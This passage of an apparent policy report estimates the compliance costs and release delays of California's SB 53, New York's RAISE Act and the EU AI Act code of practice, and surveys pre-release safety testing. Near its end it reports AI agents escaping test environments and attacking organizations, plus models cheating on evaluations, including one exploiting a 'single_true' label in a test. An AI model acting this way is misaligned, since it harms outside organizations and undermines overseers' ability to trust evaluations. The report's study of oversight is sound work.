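The estimate also leaves out some potentially larger costs. It counts the hours spent recording test results, choosing an auditor and preparing for the audit, but not the hours spent running the tests or the auditor's fee. It excludes the cost of the safeguards that the bill required and of the ban on releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk". Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the attorney general would have had extraordinary discretion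 to decide what that phrase meant. A developer trying to satisfy an unclear standard could easily have spent more on extra testing and legal advice than on all the paperwork. The March 2026 amendments then removed the ban.

### What the final laws add and take away

Because of those amendments, complying with both laws should cost a developer less than twice as much as complying with California's alone. The two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster. A company can therefore reuse the documents it wrote for SB 53. The amendments also cut New York's maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which gives companies less reason to spend heavily on avoiding violations. In *With the RAISE Act, New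 York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) call the remaining differences "minor but meaningful".

Some of those differences cost money. Developers need a process for reporting incidents to New York within 72 hours, and they must send the state separate summaries of the risks from internal use. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) suggests that companies try to negotiate a less frequent schedule for the summaries, which the law allows. The company disclosure statement should cost little to prepare.

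The largest new cost may be the fee that large developers pay to fund the New York office that enforces the RAISE Act. Each developer pays a share, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. If the office cost $2 million a year, the amount California's Justice Department expected its own work on SB 53 to cost, and five developers split that evenly, each would pay $400,000 a year. At $100 an hour, that would pay for 4,000 hours of work, more than the highest estimate for all the RAISE paperwork. But a fee doesn't take anyone away from building or testing a model, so even a large one would be unlikely to delay development.

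Audits could also return under a bill in the New York State Senate (2026) that would introduce outside verification of developers' compliance. The Claude document estimated that an audit would take 300 to 400 hours of a developer's time in the first year and 200 to 280 in each later year, which would make it one of the more expensive duties even without the auditor's fee.

### How much of the work is new

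Supporters of these laws have mostly argued that developers already do the required work. Alex Bores, the assemblymember who wrote the RAISE Act, said it would require few changes from most AI companies. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a clause-by-clause review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, made the same case in more detail. He wrote that most of the affected labs already published safety protocols and would only need to add the tests they intended to run. He put the burden at a tiny fraction of their costs but gave no figure. Opponents were no more exact. A coalition letter on the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* page warned of "unworkable burdens".

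If the supporters are right, the estimates are too high. The Claude document allows 400 to 600 hours for writing a safety protocol, but most of that isn't a compliance cost for a company that already has one. Subtracting all of those hours would reduce the total in the last row of the table from between 1,100 and 1,550 hours to between 700 and 950. That subtracts a little too much, because a company's lawyers will want to read the protocol more carefully once the state can fine the company for breaking it. A newcomer without a protocol would still have to do all the work.

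Bores and his co-sponsor also argued, in *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (Gounardes, 2025), that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and others had shown the RAISE Act's duties to be feasible by choosing to follow the EU's code of practice. This is decent evidence that large companies can meet such duties, but weaker evidence that the duties are cheap, because a company might accept a considerable cost to stay on good terms with European regulators.

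All of these forecasts concern bills or proposals from before SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, so they don't draw on what developers have spent complying with it. Developers can now count the hours they spend on compliance. A figure from even one developer that separated new work from what it already did would be more useful than any of the estimates above.

The delay also depends on who does the work. The Claude document estimates 200 to 300 hours of technical work on the safety protocol, and some of the record-keeping would need engineers too. Much of the rest is legal review, staff training, contracts and filing, which people who train models don't normally do. Three hundred hours is less than two months of one engineer's time. Even five times that would be less than a year for one engineer, and a company could divide the work among several people.

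The work could delay a launch if a company had to rush it. Version A would have taken effect 90 days after becoming law, and a developer would have needed its protocol in place before deploying a model. Six people working full time could have done the 2,800 hours of work in that time. The final version gave developers nine months, from late March 2026 to January 2027. Paperwork on this scale seems unlikely to delay a model by more than a few days, unless it fell to someone the company couldn't spare or managers left it until the week of the launch.

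## The burden of the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act covers more models than the California and New York laws and, with its code of practice, sets more conditions for releasing them. Its duties for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, took effect on August 2, 2025. The European Commission could not enforce them until a year later, as the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide to the rules, explains. For models already on the market, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, an article from a technology-law society.

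### What the Act requires

Under guidance in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model can count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language, images or video. A provider of such a model has up to four duties, listed in the European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as amended up to July 2026:

- keep technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model, and hand it over if the authorities ask;
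- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect owners' refusals to let others mine their work;
- publish a summary of the training data, using an official template.

Providers of free, open-source models don't have to keep the technical documentation or inform the companies that build on them, unless the model poses a "systemic risk". CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, puts the current threshold for systemic risk at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. *Article 55* places heavier duties on the developers of all models that pose such a risk. They must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious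 incidents "without undue delay" and protect the model and its hardware from attack.

None of these duties requires the Commission to approve a model before release, but under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may afterward ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and can make any safeguards the provider offers there legally binding.

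### The Code of Practice, step by step

The Act gives little detail on how to do all this. Independent experts therefore wrote the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which developers can follow to show that they comply. Its chapter on safety and security sets out the steps for models with systemic risk.

A provider's first deadline can come before its model has been trained. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the systemic-risk threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computing in advance, so the law firm Steptoe advises them to estimate the total computing before a large training run and to notify the Commission then if the estimate is over the threshold. A provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite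 its size, and Article 52 does not require it to stop training while the Commission decides.

The developer then needs a safety and security framework, a company-wide document similar to the one California requires. It defines measurable "risk tiers", mostly levels of dangerous ability, and describes the safeguards needed at each. The company must formally approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. A company that approved its first framework only a week before a planned launch would have to postpone the launch by a week. The Code has no equivalent deadline for updating a framework, so this rule should rarely affect a company that already has one.

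During training, the developer runs quick, often automated tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as each time the computing used passes a certain amount. The full assessment comes before release and must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation of people. The developer must also look for other systemic risks. For each risk, it works out how harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be.

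The Code recommends at least 20 business days for most of these tests. This time covers designing, debugging, running and analyzing them, and evaluators can do some of the design before the final model is ready.

Outside evaluators must test the model too, with adequate time and access. A developer may skip this if the new model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process and, apart from minor gains, scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks. A small, cheap model may often meet these conditions, but a new flagship hardly ever will. A developer may also proceed without outsiders if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified.

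Twenty business days is four weeks. The developer in the earlier example needed 30 days to prepare a launch, so four weeks of testing alongside that work would cause no delay. If the developer waited until the end of training to look for evaluators, it would need eight weeks, with four for a public call and four for testing. It could avoid the first four by starting the search earlier.

The developer may release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable under the criteria in its framework. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and reassess the risks, and the Code sets no limit on how long this can take. CSET argues that defining the criteria beforehand stops developers from loosening them to suit a launch. This is only partly true, since a company may update its framework at any time if it explains the change and the new version is still "state-of-the-art".

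Finally, the developer writes a report on the model for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. The report is due by release, but a developer acting in good faith may deliver it up to 15 business days late if it promptly sends an interim version. The interim version must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable. The developer doesn't have to wait for a reply before releasing the model.

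| Step | Deadline | Could it hold a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | Two weeks after crossing the threshold or knowing that the model will | No |
| Approve the framework | At least two weeks before release | Yes, mainly for a company's first model |
| Give the AI Office the framework | Five business days after approval | No |
| Assess and test the model | Before release | Yes |
| Have outsiders test the model | Before release, with exceptions | Yes |
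| Add safeguards and reassess | Before release, if the risks are unacceptable | Yes, with no time limit |
| Justify the decision to release | By release, at least in an interim report | Yes, if the justification isn't ready |
| Complete the full report | Up to 15 business days after release | No, if the AI Office accepts the company's good faith |
| Report a serious incident | Two to 15 days after learning of the model's role | No |

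The rules can also delay updates to a released model. If further training or new tools would materially undermine the original justification, the developer must complete a new assessment and report before it offers the changed version. For a developer that changes its models every few weeks, these delays could add up to more than the delay to the first launch. But the developer can reuse any parts of the old assessment that still apply, which should make most updates much quicker to assess than a new model.

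### Effects on training and internal use

Most of these steps can delay only a release, but the Code could also slow development. It allows a company to continue developing or using a model, even internally, only if the risks are acceptable. If a test halfway through training showed that a model had reached a tier for which the company had no safeguards, it would have to deal with the problem before continuing. The California and New York laws have no such rule, although a company could write one into its framework.

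The EU's code of practice seems unlikely to delay development often. The developer defines the risk tiers, chooses which tests to run during training, and doesn't have to complete a full assessment until release. Any development delay would begin with the company's own finding that its model was too dangerous, and some companies would stop at that point even without the code.

The Code's security measures could cause smaller but more frequent delays by slowing researchers' daily work. They apply to unreleased models and include encrypting a model's parameters, limiting how many people can work with them directly, and reviewing the software that connects to them. A company may substitute other measures that achieve the same goals, and it already has good commercial reasons to prevent theft. Nobody seems to have measured how much the Code adds to what companies would have done anyway.

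### Cost estimates

The most detailed estimate for general-purpose models comes from The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo from a nonprofit that wanted stricter rules than those under negotiation. The researchers used public data, interviews with experts at AI companies and evaluation organizations, and the costs of similar checks in industries such as medical devices. They counted only the work they thought the rules would add.

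| Computing used in training | Internal evaluation | Outside evaluation | Documentation and quality management | Total per model | Share of investment in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €824,000 | 1.34% |
| 10^25 operations | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €981,000 | 0.42% |
| 10^26 operations | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

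The totals in euros are more useful than the percentages. The Future Society counted the full purchase price of the chips as a cost of a single model, although a developer can reuse the chips for later models, and this makes the percentages look smaller.

The memo's assumptions about time are less reassuring than its cost estimates. For the smallest model in the table, the internal evaluation takes five people three months. The Future Society assumed that each tenfold increase in computing makes this work last a third longer, so the same five people would need 5.3 months for the largest model. If they did all of it between training and release, a rule that cost 0.07% of the investment could delay the model by more than five months. Fifteen people could in principle finish in under two months, and a team could do part of the work during training. The memo doesn't consider when the work would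 happen, so it provides evidence about cost but little about delay.

The Future Society's memo also assessed a different set of rules, a European Parliament draft from June 2023. The Future Society considered this the most heavy-handed version under discussion, so it treated its cost figures as an upper bound. But the figures leave out the draft's cybersecurity and copyright duties, and the Code later added detailed security measures and incident reports. A company could, however, reuse much of its quality management system, so complying should cost less for its second model than for its first. The real cost could be higher or lower than the memo's figures, but it would have to be many times higher to strain a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

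Better-known cost estimates for the AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The rules for those systems cover uses of AI in sensitive fields, whereas the general-purpose rules apply to the underlying model. In 2021 the Commission estimated that technical documentation for a high-risk system would cost €20,000 to €30,000 and a quality management system about €330,000. Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated in 2024 that bringing a high-risk system into compliance would cost roughly $600,000, plus another $100,000 a year, according to *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI.

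These figures reveal little about frontier models, although The Future Society based its €360,000 estimate for documentation and quality management on the Commission's. The Commission, developers and their trade groups don't appear to have published any estimate for general-purpose models. The Code acknowledges that the work merits "significant investment of time and resources" but gives no figure.

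### Who signed the Code

By September 2026, 21 organizations had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it.

In July 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote on LinkedIn that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The same month, xAI said it supported the safety chapter but considered the copyright terms an overreach and other parts harmful to innovation. Google signed but warned that the Act and the Code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe. It objected particularly to anything that departed from EU copyright law, slowed approvals or exposed trade secrets. Anthropic said the Code promoted the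 transparency and safety practices it already favored.

These statements are weak evidence about delay, since none of the companies said how much time it expected to lose. Signing also doesn't prove that the Code is a light burden, because the Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Companies that don't sign must show compliance another way, for example by comparing their own measures with the Code's. Kodama and Chen note that these companies may also face more requests for information and for access to their models. Google could therefore have signed the Code despite disliking it, because not signing seemed harder.

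### How much of the work is new

The argument that the Code mostly records existing practice is based on how much it overlaps with what companies had already accepted. CSIS compared nine frameworks and found the same four measures in all of them: a safety framework, some publication of that framework, risk assessment and risk mitigation. The nine included the voluntary commitments that leading companies made in Seoul in 2024 and a proposal by Anthropic. A developer that already did these things would mainly have to adapt its documents.

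CSET welcomed the Code but reached nearly the opposite conclusion from CSIS, describing the safety chapter as going "far beyond current industry practices". It cited one assessment in which almost no company had defined how much risk was acceptable, and another in which fewer than half reported substantive tests for abilities linked to large-scale dangers such as biological terrorism. The Code's glossary supports CSET, since it defines "state of the art" as going beyond best practice. CSIS and CSET can both be right, because companies had agreed to the broad measures but many were not carrying them out as thoroughly as the Code requires. The extra work was therefore probably greatest for companies that tested least.

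CSET was writing in July 2025, just before the duties took effect. Signatories have since had more than a year to adapt, and they have already done the work of writing a first framework or building a first set of tests. They still have to do yearly framework reviews, outside evaluations and reports for new models.

The documentation and copyright rules add work that has little to do with catastrophic risk. The Code requires signatories to record their training in the Commission's format and keep the records for ten years after release. Developers would keep records without a law, but probably not in that format or for that long. Signatories must also give copyright owners a contact point for complaints and use technical safeguards that make the model less likely to reproduce protected work, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Most of the work of excluding material whose owners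 have refused its use happens before training, when the developer collects its data. Leaving out this material could make a model slightly worse, but it wouldn't delay the model unless the developer found after training had begun that it had missed a refusal.

These duties partly overlap with other laws. A company that has assessed its model for California must still assess the risk of harmful manipulation, which the Californian law doesn't cover. The Code requires it to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days, while California allows 15 days for most incidents its law covers. The company must also report some incidents to national authorities, and data-protection law applies separately. A developer can reduce the duplication by referring in its model report to documents it has already given the AI Office. Andrews, reporting on the Code for IAPP, an association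 of privacy professionals, noted that companies had complained about the burden of the EU's digital rules as a whole. The EU has since amended the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, but the four duties for general-purpose models remain.

### Enforcement so far

The first test of the Commission's new powers concerns incidents during development rather than a release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In separate incidents, Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. The Commission had sent them requests for information, asking among other things whether the attacks had affected any organizations based in the EU.

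The Commission may open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report of December 4 that the Commission was preparing to open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. The Commission has therefore not yet reached a finding against either company, and an investigation could end in a fine without changing any release date.

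*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disputed whether the Act covered these incidents at all. The Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 gives this view some support, because it requires developers to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of a model with systemic risk as well as from its sale or use.

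The requests have presumably taken lawyers and safety staff some time, but there is no sign that they have delayed a model. The Commission's answer on whether the Act applies to internal research could matter more. If the Act doesn't apply, the Commission can do little to slow development directly, whatever the Code says about unacceptable risks. If it does, the Commission could demand safer test environments or more checks before a company uses a new model internally, which could delay the next model as well as the release of the current one.

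## Compliance costs compared with developers' budgets

The highest estimate of the cost of complying with the RAISE Act, using the highest hourly rate, is about $1.1 million in the first year. The highest estimate for the EU's rules is €1.41 million per model. The leading developers earn that much in minutes, though a small company would notice the expense.

### What the leading developers earn and spend

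Anthropic's figures are the most reliable, because the company had to publish its accounts to sell shares. Its amended filing shows revenue of $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.382 billion a year earlier (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). It spent nearly $10 billion of that on computing and infrastructure. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that such spending is growing about fourfold a year (*Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, compared with roughly 940 at the end of 2024 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million*, 2026).

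OpenAI has put off any stock market listing until 2027, so its figures come from leaks and from what it tells investors. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the same quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026) implies costs of about $21 billion, on a measure that excludes some costs. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. The two companies' revenues aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic counts everything that cloud companies sell on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026).

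There seems to be no official figure for Google DeepMind's own revenue, spending or staff. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. This puts only a loose upper limit on Google DeepMind's share. The missing figures don't matter for the state laws, because those laws count the revenue of a developer's affiliates, and Google's is far above the $500 million threshold.

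The most expensive training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. Developing a new model costs more than a single run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth went to the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for things like experiments, synthetic training data and models that were never released. Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, out of total expenses that Epoch AI puts at about $9.7 billion.

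### The cost in minutes of revenue

The chatbots Rinehart used estimated that complying with the RAISE Act would take up to 2,800 hours in the first year. At $395 an hour, the highest rate in Rinehart's March 2025 article, that work would cost about $1.1 million. Anthropic earned $16.956 billion in the third quarter, or about $128,000 a minute, so it earned the cost of compliance in about 8.6 minutes.

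Rinehart didn't do this multiplication himself, and $395 is an odd rate to use for legal paperwork, because it is what contract front-end engineers, who build the visible parts of websites, charge. Using the same article's rate of $148 an hour for cybersecurity consultants would reduce the total to about three minutes of revenue.

However, $395 an hour is too low for Anthropic's staff. The company's personnel expenses were $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026, much of it in stock. Divided among the 5,300 people it employed in September, that is about $595,000 each, or $595 an hour for 1,000 hours of work. The real average was probably higher, since the company had fewer employees in the first half. At $595 an hour, the 2,800 hours would cost $1.67 million, or 13 minutes of revenue.

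The Future Society's highest estimate for the EU is €1.41 million for a model trained with 10^26 operations, or about $1.69 million at an assumed $1.20 to the euro. The table compares both estimates with the revenue of Anthropic, OpenAI and an imaginary company that has just crossed the $500 million threshold in the state laws.

| Company | Revenue per minute | RAISE Act, first year ($1.106 million) | EU rules, one model ($1.69 million) |
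|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $128,000 | 9 minutes | 13 minutes |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $75,500 | 15 minutes | 22 minutes |
| A company with $500 million a year | $950 | 19 hours | 30 hours |

OpenAI spends about twice its revenue, so its spending may be a better basis for comparison. The cost of the RAISE Act paperwork equals about seven minutes of that spending.

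The estimates could be badly wrong, but only a very large error would make compliance a major expense for the leading developers. If the EU's rules cost a hundred times The Future Society's figure, or $169 million per model, Anthropic would earn that amount in 22 hours. It would be less than 2% of what Anthropic spent on computing in the quarter. The company with $500 million in yearly revenue would lose a third of it.

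### Why the dollar figures can mislead

These comparisons assume that a company can always buy more hours of work. A large developer can hire more lawyers to write a framework, but it can't quickly hire someone who knows how to test whether its newest model could help make a biological weapon. It also has only one chief scientist and one head of security. The Future Society assumed that evaluating the largest model it considered would take five people more than five months. Five people are a tenth of a percent of Anthropic's staff, but they could be a large share of the employees qualified to do the evaluation.

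Anthropic's recent behavior suggests that staff are scarcer than money. The company had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Yet when it wanted more people on safety and security, it moved dozens from other technical work and began moving more than 100 from the teams that build its models (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). It may have preferred insiders for other reasons, such as secrecy, but a company with that much money would presumably have hired outsiders if enough had been available.

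A form that takes an hour to complete can also cost far more than an hour's pay if other people have to wait for it. Suppose a 100-person team at Anthropic can't proceed for one eight-hour day because a senior manager hasn't signed a risk assessment. At $595 an hour each, the team's pay for the day is $476,000, or more than two-fifths of the RAISE estimate. The company's computing cost more than $100 million a day in the third quarter, so leaving a tenth of it idle for the day would waste more than $10 million. In practice, the team would probably find other work and the chips would run other jobs, which would reduce the loss.

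Developers pay heavily to avoid waiting for chips. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion on computing under short-term commitments, which it says cost "significantly more" than its multi-year contracts. A company that pays such a premium will care much more about how a rule affects its schedule than about legal fees.

Releasing a new flagship model a week late would cost Anthropic only the revenue that the model would have added, not the full $1.29 billion or so that the company took in each week in the third quarter.

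OpenAI's results give a rough idea of how much that might be. Its revenue rose from about $6.7 billion in the second quarter to $10 billion in the third, helped by demand for its newer models and business products, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. If newer models brought in the whole $3.3 billion increase, they added about $250 million a week, more than 220 times the RAISE estimate. That could be too low, because some of the models weren't on sale for the full quarter, but it is more likely too high, because OpenAI also cut its prices sharply and would have kept growing anyway. Even a tenth of it, $25 million a week, would be over 20 times the cost of the paperwork.

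Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in one quarter, after growing by 144% in the quarter before. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to its rivals', though he also mentions problems with data retention and a possible summer lull. A developer that falls behind can evidently lose a great deal of growth. Still, Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion that quarter, so a gap of a week or two seems unlikely to drive most customers away. A new model also doesn't always raise revenue by as much as its popularity suggests. Price cuts that came with new versions, together with contractual discounts, cost Anthropic about $600 million between the two quarters.

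Even a loss of $250 million would be less than 0.2% of the money Anthropic had available. A week's wait can therefore cost far more than the paperwork and still barely affect the company's research budget.

### Smaller developers

The state laws spare most small companies twice, first through the 10^26 threshold for computing and then through the $500 million threshold for revenue.

A training run that reaches the first threshold, 10^26 operations, would cost between $120 million and $560 million under Denain and Wu's assumptions for ordinary training. They divide the number of operations by the number a chip actually performs in an hour, then multiply the resulting chip-hours by the price of a chip-hour. They assume a chip with a top speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second that achieves 15% to 35% of that speed, at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. The run would then need between 80 million and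 187 million chip-hours. Newer chips would lower the cost.

Few small companies can afford to train a model that California's or New York's law would cover. Denain and Wu studied two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which spent $141 million and $216 million on research computing in roughly a year. By their estimates, MiniMax spent about $32 million of this on final training runs and Z.ai about $27 million. Neither company is likely to have trained a model covered by either law in that period.

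A company that passes 10^26 operations but earns less than $500 million doesn't have to publish a framework, summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, send the state summaries of risks from internal use, register in New York or help pay for the regulator. It must still report incidents and publish the basic transparency report with each new model, and California still forbids it to punish safety staff who report a serious danger. New York's incident rules, including the 24-hour deadline for the most urgent incidents, apply to any frontier developer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. These duties should cost little in an ordinary year, but a small company that had a serious incident would have to meet the same deadlines as Google.

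The threshold is based on revenue, so a developer with billions of dollars from investors and no product would count as small. A company that has just passed $500 million has the same duties as Anthropic but a fraction of the revenue. The RAISE estimate is 0.22% of that company's yearly revenue, about 136 times Anthropic's share if Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is multiplied by four to estimate a full year. If the company earned $1.4 million per employee, as Anthropic did in the year to September 2025, it would have about 360 people, and the 2,800 hours would take up the time of about one and a half of them. This could delay a launch if one of them was the only person who could test the model, but it would hardly stop the company from growing.

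The EU's rules cover much smaller models, applying the heavier duties from 10^25 training operations, whatever the developer's revenue. By the same calculation, a training run of that size costs between $12 million and $56 million. The Future Society estimated the cost of compliance for such a model at €981,000, or about $1.18 million, which is between 2% and 10% of the cost of the run. The Future Society's own table, which counted the full price of the chips, gives a share of 0.42%. Compliance would be a smaller share of a developer's total spending on research computing, because final training runs are a minority of that spending.

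### Do fixed costs favor the largest companies?

Critics of AI regulation have long worried that compliance takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. A framework takes about as many hours to write for a company with $500 million in revenue as for one with $50 billion. Rinehart warns that compliance costs could fall disproportionately on "smaller innovators". Each new jurisdiction can add to the fixed cost. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, calls New York's law "another unique state standard", despite the amendments that brought it closer to California's. If the rules discouraged challengers, the leading developers would have less reason to hurry, and development could slow even if no model had to wait for a regulator.

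The reply is that other costs exclude challengers long before compliance costs do. In 2024 Epoch AI forecast that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, which only the best-funded organizations could pay. Even at the low end of the calculation above, a run of 10^26 operations costs over 100 times the RAISE estimate, and a company would also need to pay for experiments and staff. An investor who can finance all that won't withdraw over another $1 million. Because of the thresholds, a new company also avoids most of the compliance work until it has substantial sales.

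The reply is convincing for disclosure rules. The ratio favors incumbents, but 0.22% of revenue is too little to decide who competes. The reply may become less convincing as computing gets cheaper, because 10^26 operations will cost less each year while the framework will take just as long to write. The same could happen because, as Denain and Wu point out, a company that learns from the leaders' results could copy them for a fraction of the original cost.

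The objection is stronger against compulsory testing. There are few outside evaluators, and a large developer can book them months ahead or keep its own team, while a smaller one may have to wait. A two-month wait costs a company with one model far more than a company that can keep selling five others.

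## How long safety testing takes before a release

Outside evaluators rarely get as long as a month with a frontier model before its release. For models released between February 2025 and April 2026, most of the periods that developers and evaluators disclosed were about a week. Many of the figures below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a collection of passages from system cards and evaluators' reports. Its compiler used Claude Opus 4.6 to gather the passages and checked only some of them, so a few may be wrong.

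Two of the evaluators are government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The other three are nonprofits. METR measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, Apollo Research looks for deception, and SecureBio studies biological risks.

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Access or testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Mostly one week |
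| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI's figure) or three weeks (METR's) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work, starting four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
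| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | Three working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These models may not be typical, because developers and evaluators often don't disclose how long a test lasted. METR (2026), for example, listed the kinds of access OpenAI gave it to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, but not how long that access lasted. Still, the missing cases probably include few long tests. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, evaluators have rarely had access more than a few weeks before launch.

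METR received GPT-5 on July 10, 2025, and OpenAI released it on August 7. The interval matches the EU code's 20 business days, but METR delivered its preliminary results on August 1, and its access may have ended before the release. No other evaluator in the table had as long. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) contrasts the EU's figure with the one week that evaluators had for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

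### The steps of a test

Much of the work of testing a frontier model can start while the model is still in training. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 companies' policies. Nine of them specify when or how often the company will test, typically during training, before release and again afterward.

Developers can build the tests without the new model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company was already working on new biology tests before it began testing Astra. The tests used unpublished laboratory data, and OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts to help decide what score would be worrying. Trying tests on unfinished versions of a model can also expose faults in the tests. In one of OpenAI's older biology tests, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told that only one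 would. Some unfinished versions worked this out from a label in the test software that included "single_true".

Automated tests take little human effort to run, but people have to check the results. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 attempts as possible cheating. METR's staff reviewed all 27 and judged that 14 were cheating. Counting those 14 as failures reduced the model's "time horizon" from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, at which the model succeeds half the time. A developer can run the same tests on an unfinished version of a model, but later training may add abilities, so the developer needs to repeat at least the most important tests on the final model.

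Evaluators also have to find out what a model can do at its best. They may test a version that the developer hasn't trained to refuse dangerous requests, or give the model better tools and more attempts. This testing works best on a version close to the final one, because a method that suits one version may not suit the next. METR tried GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with two alternative software setups and thought both made the model perform worse, but couldn't complete a like-for-like comparison during the assessment.

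Expert-led trials can be quick when the model carries out most of the steps. Under the supervision of OpenAI's security experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a web browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. That attack targeted a version without some protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. Laboratory studies of whether a model helps novices do biology are slower because people have to carry out the experiments. A company can release a model before these studies finish if it assumes the model could help novices and adds safeguards. OpenAI didn't wait for new studies of Astra. It assumed as a precaution that the model could give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, applied the matching safeguards, and acknowledged that later laboratory studies might change its conclusion.

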